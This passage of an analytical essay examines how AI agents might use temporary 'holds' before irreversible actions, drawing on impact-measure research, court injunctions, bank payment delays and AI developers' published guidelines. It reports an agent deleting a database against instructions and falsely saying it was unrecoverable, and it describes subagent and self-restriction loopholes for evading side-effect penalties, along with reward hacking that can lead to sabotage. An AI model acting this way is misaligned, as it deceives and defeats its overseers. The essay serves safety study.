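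The one-step comparison creates the problem with the door, which the 2020 paper presents as a worked example, not a training experiment. The agent has to open the door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The measure penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the baseline of doing nothing already includes a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door.

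Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that an agent should undo the effects of steps it took along the way, such as opening the door, but not the result the task was meant to achieve. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every moment the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task's result might also outweigh the penalty for new side effects, that many tasks have no clear finish, and that an agent earning a reward at every moment has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal diagram to mark which states follow from completing the task, but say this works only when the task has a definite goal, and they regard the problem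 as unsolved.

They also show that a penalty can measure the wrong thing. In their example, an AI system running a chemical plant is penalized for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Likewise, an archive agent penalized for the number of files it changes could alter one important file to avoid changing a hundred unimportant ones.

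The weight on the penalty is also hard to set. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent causes side effects. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight in steps may jump straight from a useless agent to an unsafe one. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates a limit. These guarantees are valuable if the scores behind them are sound, but the designer still has to choose a baseline.

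### Handing the job to another program

The researcher Stuart Armstrong found a loophole that doesn't depend on a badly chosen weight. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot on a small board earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. To limit the robot's power, the measure tracks how quickly that particular robot could reach a red button. The robot can assemble three nearby pieces into a second robot, or subagent.

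If the measure uses the one-step baseline, the penalty is zero whenever the robot does nothing. The robot builds the subagent, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction, and switches it on. During this time, the first robot can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so the measure records no change. The first robot then does nothing and incurs no penalty, while the subagent pursues the reward without limit.

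A baseline in which the robot never acted is harder to game, but the trick can still work. The shortest path to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot would be penalised for taking it. The subagent can take that path while the first robot stays at home, no nearer to the red button. This works only if the first robot gives up some control, because the measure would count an ability to order the subagent onto the red button as part of the first robot's own power.

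Armstrong concludes that subagents can defeat a penalty on having too much power, but not one on having too little. Attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit an agent's power, is therefore more vulnerable to subagents than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve the agent's options.

The same trick works without a second robot. If the first robot disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without ever counting as able to press it. The measure depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its penalty by restricting itself. In the archive, the agent could schedule a script to publish the letters in a week and then give up its own access to them. A measure that penalizes only gains in the agent's own power would not penalize this plan.

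One proposed repair compares the whole future with the subagent to the future without it, so that the subagent's effects count. Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replies that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks may be impossible. He adds that the penalty for building a subagent must exceed the penalty the agent avoids by building it. Others in the discussion answer that the measure need only identify the state before the subagent existed. A commenter on the longer post considers dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but concludes that this would give the agent a reason to stop nearby humans from becoming too capable.

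Armstrong worked through these examples by hand and didn't train agents on them. The examples show that the loophole exists, but not that a learning system would find it. But language-model agents often start other programs as part of ordinary work, so they would need no unusual ability to use the loophole.

### Accident or intent?

The gridworld agents learned which actions earned the highest score, without intending to deceive anyone, but the score was wrong. Lindner and colleagues define the side effects they study as those that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward, so the problem is the reward rather than the learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that optimising a proxy often inevitably worsens performance. It also notes that each term a designer adds to a reward gives the system something new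 to exploit, and a bonus for reversibility is such a term.

To game the check deliberately, an agent must also have some grasp of what the trustees want, and choose a step because it passes the check while defeating their purpose. Accidental exploitation may lead to deliberate gaming, since the survey also cites evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to commit sabotage or fake agreement with their training goals.

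The evidence for the seven failures is uneven:

| Failure | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|
| Nobody will pay for the undo | Argued; tests of real tools show undo steps that leave something behind, but not agents exploiting this |
| Small steps add up | Observed in the office assistant that delayed one meeting almost 50 times |
| People rely on the hold | A mild form observed, in users who arrived early because of their assistants |
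| The hold becomes the status quo | Argued from studies of people and defaults |
| The agent labels its own actions | Errors observed, including the false confessions and Mythos 5's belief that the real internet was simulated; deliberate mislabelling argued |
| The agent blocks other people's choices | Observed in gridworlds; argued for language-model agents |
| The agent misuses novelty or framing | Argued; models do hold back needlessly, but the tests don't show why |

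"Argued" describes the support for each claim. Deployed systems may still have behaved this way, but none of the observations in the table establishes that an agent deliberately got around a rule about reversibility.

The distinction affects what the library should do next. Suppose the agent keeps choosing storage with a £9,000 retrieval fee, so the library adds the fee to its check. If the agent then picks a service with cheap, quick retrieval, the flaw was probably in the measure. If it picks one with free retrieval that takes three months, the library may have found another innocent gap in the measure, or the agent may be working around the rule, and the library can't tell which from this one change. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the agent chose the slow service only when it believed that nobody would check.

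## What conditions should a temporary measure carry?

A library can't foresee every way an agent might get around a rule about reversibility, but it can attach conditions to each hold so that a bad one ends soon and someone compensates for part of the loss. Courts, banks and hospitals already take temporary measures while a decision is pending, and their rules suggest what those conditions should be.

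### How strong must the case for a hold be?

A preliminary injunction is a court order that forbids or requires something until the trial. The judge has to decide on incomplete evidence, so either answer may be a mistake. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that the judge should choose the course that minimises the costs of being mistaken, and expressed this as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if:

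P × Hp > (1 - P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Suppose P is 0.3, Hp is 100 and Hd is 30. The left side is then 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the right side is 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the judge grants the injunction even though the plaintiff will probably lose. With these harms, any chance of winning above about 23% is enough. If the harms were equal, the plaintiff would need a better than even chance.

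In the terms used for the archive, harm is "irreparable" here if compensation would be inadequate, whether or not restoration is possible. A sale that the plaintiff loses this month won't come back, but the harm is reparable if the defendant can pay for it after the trial. If later payment could cover 90 of the plaintiff's 100, Hp would be only 10. The comparison would then be 3 against 21, and the judge would refuse.

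Whether money can repair a harm also depends on whether the party that owes it can pay. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. American Hospital Supply was holding unsold staplers estimated to be worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Damages could have covered a loss on that stock, but Hospital Products was insolvent and probably could not have paid them. That was the main reason the court treated the harm as irreparable, and it upheld the injunction.

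Posner called the formula a distillation of factors that courts already considered, not a new legal standard, but Judge Swygert's dissent accused the majority of a "wholesale revision" of the law. Posner also accepted that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and nobody had quantified the distributor's loss in this case. An agent should probably treat the formula as a checklist too, because it can always produce numbers for P, Hp and Hd, and the result will look more certain than the guesses it is based on.

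The formula also needs a correction for bystanders. Posner includes harm to third parties by adding it to Hp or Hd. Suppose the injunction in the example would also harm bystanders by 10. Adding this to Hd gives 0.7 × 40 = 28, still less than 30, so the judge grants the injunction. But the bystanders lose their 10 even if the plaintiff deserves to win. Counting their loss in full gives 21 + 10 = 31, which is more than 30, so the judge should refuse. An agent whose hold stops other donors' deletions should also count the harm to those donors in full.

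Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a British bank may delay a customer's payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer brought it about by fraud or dishonesty. The rule targets criminals who trick people into sending them money. It covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised, and the bank must establish its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.

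The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that these grounds need an objective factual foundation. An unusual payment is a reason to make inquiries, but it isn't necessarily suspicious. The regulator removed a list of risk factors from its draft after some firms objected that it would encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item on the list. A library that gave its agent a list of "signs of a novel case" could expect the same problem.

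A threshold of this kind is useful because a bank can lose much more by letting a fraudulent payment through than by delaying an honest one. Banks have had to reimburse victims of this type of fraud since October 2024. Suppose a delay leads to a £10 late fee, which the bank must refund, while a fraudulent payment would lose it £5,000. If a delay always prevented the fraud, the bank would save money by delaying any payment with more than a one in 500 chance of being fraudulent. It would then delay hundreds of honest payments for each fraud it stopped. An agent whose operator blames it for lost letters but never for a week's delay would have a similar incentive to delay, and a separate threshold limits the harm.

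### Setting an end date

A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before that side can be heard. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a summary of the federal rule, the applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it. The order lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it.

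Other parts of the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, keep the case moving during those two weeks. The court must hold a hearing at the earliest possible time. If the party who obtained the order doesn't pursue a preliminary injunction at that hearing, the court must dissolve the order. The opponent can also ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice.

For payments, the limit is shorter. A bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. The Treasury's explanatory memorandum, in a copy published by Better Regulation, says that the 2024 rule allows up to a further 72 hours, but the regulations set the limit at the end of the fourth business day after receipt. A payment ordered on a Thursday would normally arrive by Friday, but the bank may hold it until the following Wednesday, five calendar days later. Within that limit, the bank may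 delay the payment only for as long as it needs to make its inquiries.

Some firms asked what a bank should do if it is still suspicious of a payment on the last day of a delay but has learned nothing more. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that delaying a payment doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse it. The bank therefore has to pay or refuse under the ordinary rules when the delay ends.

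Hospitals sometimes use time-limited trials of intensive care, in which the doctors and the patient's family agree to try treatment for a set number of days. They write down beforehand which signs would count as recovery and which as failure, and set a date to meet and compare the patient's condition with the list. This could help in a case like that of Paula, the premature baby whose doctors refused to withdraw a treatment they would have been willing to withhold. If her doctors and family had agreed before the birth to a one-week trial, stopping after a week would have been one of the expected outcomes.

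Such an agreement can't make a reluctant doctor stop, and a patient may be better in one way and worse in another. But the idea suits the archive well, because waiting is useful mainly if somebody learns something. The agent could record that the hold is meant to find out whether the donor left a note with his solicitor, get advice on copyright, and give the trustees time to read the letters. There is no reason to wait until Monday if the solicitor and the lawyer reply by Wednesday and the trustees have read everything, and a second week won't help if the solicitor and the lawyer are never going to reply.

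### When a temporary stay runs on

Courts have their own version of the endless hold. When someone appeals a court's order, the higher court can stay, or suspend, the order until the appeal is over. It must first consider four factors, including how likely the appeal is to succeed. If it needs time to do that, it can issue an administrative stay, a shorter suspension that lasts while it decides whether to grant the longer one.

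In early 2024 a federal district court blocked a Texas law that let the state arrest certain migrants and order them to leave for Mexico. Texas appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeal court, issued a one-sentence administrative stay and left the request for a proper stay to another panel of judges. On 19 March the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

Barrett (2024), in *United States v. Texas*, agreed with that outcome but warned that a court might put off the four-factor test for too long. She wrote that an administrative stay should last only as long as the court needs to make an intelligent decision on the request. She suggested that the Supreme Court might one day have to treat a long administrative stay as the full stay it had in effect become. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, listed five Fifth Circuit administrative stays that had lasted between 41 and 85 days.

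The Fifth Circuit responded to the warning immediately. Vladeck, a law professor who writes about the Supreme Court, reports that it scheduled a hearing on the stay request and lifted the administrative stay, which put the Texas law on hold again by 10:44 that night. This suggests that the earlier delay was due more to scheduling than to the difficulty of the question.

The case also shows that a pause may not be a holding action. The Fifth Circuit had suspended an order blocking the Texas law, so the suspension allowed the law to take effect. The district court had found that nobody could undo the removal of people under that law. The archive agent would make the same mistake if a trustee had locked the letters against deletion and the agent suspended the lock "pending review".

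Sotomayor argued that an administrative stay should at least preserve the status quo and have a time limit. The time limit is clear enough, but Barrett pointed out that courts have no settled way to define the status quo. In this case, it could have meant the situation on the day before Texas passed the law, the day before the lawsuit, or the day the appeal court received the request. Choosing a baseline for an impact measure raises the same difficulty. For the archive, "preserve the status quo" might mean keeping the letters or letting the nightly routine run as usual, so the library should tell the agent to preserve the trustees' options instead.

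She also denied that such stays are neutral. A court that issues one makes a quick judgement about which mistake would do more harm in the meantime. The archive agent makes the same kind of judgement when it seals the letters, and it should record its reasons so that the trustees can disagree with them.

### When the hold would settle the case

An interim order can unintentionally decide a dispute. *N.W.L. Ltd v Woods* (Diplock, Fraser and Scarman, 1979) was an appeal about a cargo ship, the Nawala, whose new owners had replaced her Norwegian crew with a much cheaper one from Hong Kong. A transport workers' federation asked port workers in England to boycott the ship unless the owners met its terms on pay. The owners asked for interim injunctions against the federation's officials. If a court had stopped the boycott, the ship could have unloaded and sailed, leaving little to decide at a trial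 months later.

English judges can normally grant an interim injunction without predicting who will win. *Commercial Injunction* (Hill, 2025) sets out the usual approach, which dates from the 1975 case *American Cyanamid*. The judge checks that there is a serious issue to try, then asks whether damages would adequately compensate either side for a wrong decision. If that leaves doubt, the judge takes the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice" to one side or the other. When the risks of such prejudice to each side are similar, the judge may also consider the strength of their cases.

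In *NWL Ltd v Woods*, Lord Diplock described an exception that applies when granting or refusing the order would in practice end the case and money could not make up for the loser's harm. The judge should then also weigh how likely the claimant would have been to win at trial. This is sensible because the losing side may never get a full hearing.

The seal on the letters would have this effect on the scholar if his book went to press on Thursday and the trustees didn't meet until the following Monday. In such cases English judges, who have authority to rule on the merits, look harder at them. The agent lacks that authority, so it should take the question to a human sooner. A trustee on call could hear from the scholar and the heirs by telephone on Wednesday and decide about the book, leaving the other questions for Monday.

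Courts also tend to be more careful with orders that require action than with orders that forbid it, because a mistaken requirement usually does more damage. But the label isn't decisive. In a 2025 judgment that Hill quotes, the judge thought an order to help pay disputed money into escrow was closer to a prohibition, because it kept things as they were. By that reasoning, an agent that moves the letters to safe storage is intervening less than it appears to.

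### Telling people and paying them

A bank that delays a payment must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and what information or action it needs from them. It must do this by the end of the business day after it received the order, unless telling the customer would be unlawful. HM Treasury requires this notice only for the payer. Some consultation respondents pointed out that a merchant waiting for the money might assume the customer had cancelled and withhold the goods, even though the payment could still arrive days later. An archive agent should therefore notify everyone the hold affects, including donors who never asked for anything.

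The bank must also refund any charges and interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. The Financial Conduct Authority reads this narrowly. The bank owes the late fee and interest if the delay makes a customer late with a credit card bill, but nothing for an investment the customer missed. On that reading, the scholar could recover the fee for changing a train ticket but nothing for missing his press deadline.

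Courts instead put the risk of a wrong order on the party who asks for it. In US federal courts, the applicant normally has to give security to cover the costs and damages of anyone found to have been wrongfully restrained. The rules collected in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* allow the restrained party to claim on the security by a motion in the same case. In England, the applicant usually promises to pay such damages, and the court may ask for security if the promise looks doubtful. English judges sometimes relax this for poor applicants, since otherwise only the rich could get protection.

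Security may not make up for the harm a temporary measure causes. American Hospital Supply posted a $5 million bond, but Posner noted that the bond only capped what Hospital Products could recover, and that Hospital Products would still have to prove its losses. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, so any payment might have come too late to save it. Compensation also does little for the heirs, who object that strangers may read a dead man's letters.

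### Seven conditions for the archive

| Condition | Model | In the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Banks' "reasonable grounds" | The letters will be gone before the trustees can meet, and a search of the minutes has found no earlier ruling |
| Expiry date | 14 days for orders without notice; four business days for payments | Ten days, which leaves three spare after the planned meeting |
| Limit on renewal | Barrett's warning | One extension, which only a trustee can grant |
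| Notice | Banks' duty to explain a delay | A message to the heirs, the scholar and any affected donor by the next working day |
| Named decision-maker | The agreed meeting in a time-limited trial | The chair of the trustees, with a named deputy |
| Compensation | Court security; banks' liability for charges | The library refunds direct expenses, whatever the ruling |
| Stricter review if the hold would settle the matter | *NWL Ltd v Woods* | A trustee on call decides about the book before Thursday |

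The case for holding easily meets the threshold on the first night. Suppose deleting letters that the trustees would have kept does harm of 10, and sealing them for a week does harm of 3. On Posner's formula, the agent should hold if there is more than about a 23% chance that the trustees would keep the letters. If it counts the harm of the seal in full, because people suffer it whoever turns out to be right, the threshold is 30%. Estimates of these chances and harms can be poor, but a rough estimate is good enough for a decision like this.

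A restraining order's expiry date is harder to apply to the letters. A court can often still intervene after a restraining order lapses and the defendant is free to act again, but when the hold on the letters lapses, the routine deletes them. The library could instead keep the letters sealed until somebody lifts the seal, but then they would stay closed for good if the board never met. Each default also gives somebody a reason to obstruct the meeting, since delay benefits the heirs if the letters are deleted on day ten, and benefits anyone who wants them kept closed if the seal continues.

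It seems better for the decision to pass to another person when the hold expires. If the trustees haven't ruled by day ten, the deputy must either rule or extend the hold once, in writing and with reasons. Any further extension should count as a decision to close the letters, and the trustees should have to defend it as one. This follows Barrett's suggestion about overlong stays. The arrangement still fails if the deputy doesn't answer either, so the library needs to decide in advance what happens then. Keeping the letters sealed and reporting the failure to an outside body, such as the library's regulator, would at least leave the choice open.

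### Where the comparison with an AI agent fails

An agent can't post a bond, because it owns nothing to lose. The library can set money aside to compensate people harmed by a hold, but the threat of paying won't make the agent more careful, as it might a company. The financial pressure falls on the library, which can respond by making the threshold for a hold stricter or by turning the agent off.

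Agents also act far more often than courts do, so a time limit that works for one order may not work for many. If an agent starts ten holds every night and each lasts 14 days, 140 will be open at once, all within their limits. A library therefore needs a cap on the number of open holds as well as on the length of each. When the agent reaches the cap, it should alert a human rather than let the next collection disappear.

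The biggest difference is that court procedure relies on opponents. A defendant who thinks an order is wrong can ask the judge to dissolve it, and has a strong reason to. In the archive, the heirs and the scholar can argue with each other, but the donor is dead and the people named in the letters may not know the letters exist. The library may have to ask someone to argue against a hold, and it should make the hold expire on its set date even if nobody complains.

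Unlike a litigant, who must ask a judge for an injunction, the agent both proposes the hold and carries it out. Banks are a closer match because they delay payments without asking a judge. The statutory threshold, the fixed limit, the notice and the refund partly replace the judge. These safeguards work partly because a customer whose payment has not arrived will usually ring the bank to ask why.

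## What are AI systems told to do, and what do they do?

The archive agent probably runs on a commercial language model, so its behaviour before midnight depends partly on how the model's developer trained it. Anthropic publishes the standards it aims for in its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI does the same for its GPT models in the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It accepts that rules make more sense when mistakes would be severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The case of the letters is new, which favours judgement, but deleting them is permanent, which favours a rule.

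Anthropic also worries about what a model might learn from a narrow rule. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. An agent trained to seal every disputed file could learn something similar.

The limit on Claude's judgement is firmer when humans want to intervene. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic thinks Claude rarely does harm by stopping when Anthropic itself asks. But it also holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, so Claude can't assume that stopping on its own initiative is harmless. On the first night, nobody has told the archive agent to stop, so stopping would be its own decision.

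Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns before a task rather than abandon it midway, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than leave halfway through. If Claude does depart from what people have asked, it should prefer the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. In the archive, the clean-up routine will finish even if the agent stops. Suspending it is cautious in the sense of minimizing loss, but not in the sense of minimizing interference.

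Anthropic comes closest to describing a holding action in its advice on long autonomous tasks. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask someone its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. This advice would suit an agent that was about to delete the letters itself, but it helps less when the deletion is part of someone else's routine and the agent has to step in to prevent it.

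### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI added principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says the scope should cover which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The agent may not go beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Instead, it must tell the user and ask for a wider scope.

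An archive agent whose scope doesn't include suspending the routine would therefore have to ask first, and nobody would answer before midnight, so the library has to authorise holds in advance. It also has to consider the shutdown timer that OpenAI requires in every scope. When the timer runs out, the agent does nothing until somebody confirms a new scope. If the agent must renew the suspension every night and its timer runs out on Wednesday, the routine will delete the letters before the trustees meet.

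Within its scope, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and favour steps that are easy to undo and cause little disruption to users or anyone else. When the user's goals or values are unclear, it should minimise the irreversible losses a misunderstanding could cause. If it still doesn't know which trade-off the user would prefer, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible possibilities. Sealing the letters fits this standard well, because a week's seal is tolerable whether the trustees eventually publish, close or destroy them.

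One of OpenAI's examples is close to a holding action. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. But the model asks for agreement before it archives anything, and the user is there to reply. The example doesn't show what the model should do if the emails are about to disappear and the user is asleep.

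OpenAI also prefers steps that the assistant can reverse to steps that the user would have to reverse. This is convenient when an agent manages an inbox, but it is a bad guide to holding actions if it leads the agent to keep control of undoing them. OpenAI partly addresses this by advising agents to prepare for a crash or a stop order before they do anything irreversible, for example by making a backup and documenting how to reverse their work.

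OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict. In the archive case, this amounts to the do-nothing rule, so the routine would delete the letters.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and clearer guidance on authorisation. It also moves the rules on controlling side effects from "root", the highest level of authority, to the "user" level. Users and developers can therefore explicitly override these rules, which nobody could do in a conversation when they were at root level.

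The blogger thezvi compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and regrets this change, but also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. The change could matter more to outsiders. If the library, as the customer, can waive the preference for reversible steps, the heirs lose a protection without having any say.

Under a related rule that stays at root level, a model must treat its side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. That rule covers the kind of mistake Anthropic's Mythos 5 made when it took the real internet for a simulated one.

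In the new text, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI wants the model to help people think a choice through, but not to treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. This supports waiting for the trustees to decide even when the agent is good at predicting their decision.

Other examples concern instructions that don't quite fit the case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check once, then order it if the user confirms the exception. But if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking, because the instruction wasn't meant to cover that. In another example, an agent has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000, but must still stop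 if there is a problem with the bank details.

Both companies recognise options between going ahead and refusing, such as asking, choosing a reversible method or continuing with other work. Neither appears to treat holding as a separate option, with rules for when a hold may begin, how long it may last and who must end it. A library would have to supply those rules itself.

### Do the models follow the documents?

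Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. CNA reports that the Model Spec update followed OpenAI's disclosure that, during testing, an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

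*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure compliance. The tests cover text-only conversations and not yet agents at work, so a good score wouldn't show that a model pauses before deleting a file.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of Claude through Anthropic's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude then classified each call. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

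A rate of 0.8% still means about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. The rate is also per call, and a long job can involve hundreds of calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. Real calls aren't independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share of jobs that include one could be much lower.

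The classification is also uncertain. Anthropic checked it against internal data where possible, but its privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records. Claude judged each call in isolation, so it would have missed many small steps that add up to a permanent change. It may also have counted simulated actions as real. The researchers couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people routinely keep earlier versions of their files, so the rate could be quite different for an agent in an archive or a hospital.

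The researchers studied stopping in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because they could follow whole sessions there. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude also classified the reasons for these stops. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action, the reason most relevant to the letters.

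Anthropic acknowledges that those figures don't show whether Claude Code stops at the right moments. It may ask unnecessary questions, and features of the product may prompt some of the stops. For holding actions, the most useful number would be the share of irreversible actions that Claude asked about before taking them. The study can't provide it, because the irreversible actions and the reasons for stopping come from separate datasets.

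People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops.) Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in this way is reasonable for changes to code, but it gives little protection against a deletion, which may be over before the user notices.

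The study covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and the company used its own model to measure its own product. The turn length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. An agent that works alone for that long has to recognise for itself when to stop.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database anyway. It then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function himself, and it worked.

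Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any. Both measures limit what the agent can do, whereas Lemkin had relied on an instruction that the agent could ignore.

The false statement could have done as much damage as the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. If an archive agent told the trustees that the letters were gone, they too might never look for a backup. Whoever is responsible for the data should therefore try to recover it without relying on the agent's account of what is possible.

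This single incident doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, or that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The agent may have lacked reliable information about the restore function and produced a plausible answer.

### When an agent remembers its own hold

Undoing a mistake is harder than restoring Lemkin's one database when an agent keeps information for months and uses it in later decisions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose stored memories, permissions and unfinished tasks carry over from one session to the next. It identifies rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, as the rarest capability. More of the research concerns how agents accumulate and retrieve information than how they correct it or give it up. The survey covers selected research rather than products on sale, but it suggests that designers have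 few tested methods to borrow.

A full rollback has to cover everything that followed from the mistaken record, including summaries based on it and decisions those summaries influenced. Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. If an agent buys something because of a false memory, correcting the memory doesn't cancel the purchase. Ding and colleagues therefore want every outside commitment to be traceable to the internal record that authorised it, so that people can at least find what needs repair.

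The archive agent's own hold could cause this problem. Suppose the agent seals the letters on the first night and stores the note "private letters: closed". A month later another donor's letters arrive, and the agent retrieves the note and treats its provisional step as library policy, though no trustee made that ruling. If the trustees had since ordered the first box published, somebody would also have to find every later box the agent closed because of the note.

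Ding and colleagues describe the general risk that an old summary overrides new evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. The agent should instead record that the seal is provisional, which box it covers, when it expires and who can replace it with a ruling.

### The nearest tests

Neither Anthropic's study nor OpenAI's compliance tests examine whether an agent picks a sound holding action when it faces an unsettled question of value. The earlier experiments with AI systems each cover only part of that problem.

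DelegationBench, Pochampally's test of when agents should check with their users, comes closest to testing the use of holding actions, because some of its scenarios depended on whether the user could recover a file. But a model could do well by holding back at the right moment, without working out which provisional step would keep the user's options open.

Lee and colleagues tested moral choices, but their models could only act or not act. Electric Elves had a delay action that its users relied on for months, although the question was usually whether somebody would be late for a meeting.

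A direct test would combine these features. It would give the agent a dispute that no rule settles, a deadline, an absent decision-maker and a range of tools, only some of which would make a good hold. After the deadline passed, the researchers would try to carry out each possible ruling without the agent's help. The agent would fail if it sent an email but let the letters disappear, or if it saved the letters but kept the only key.
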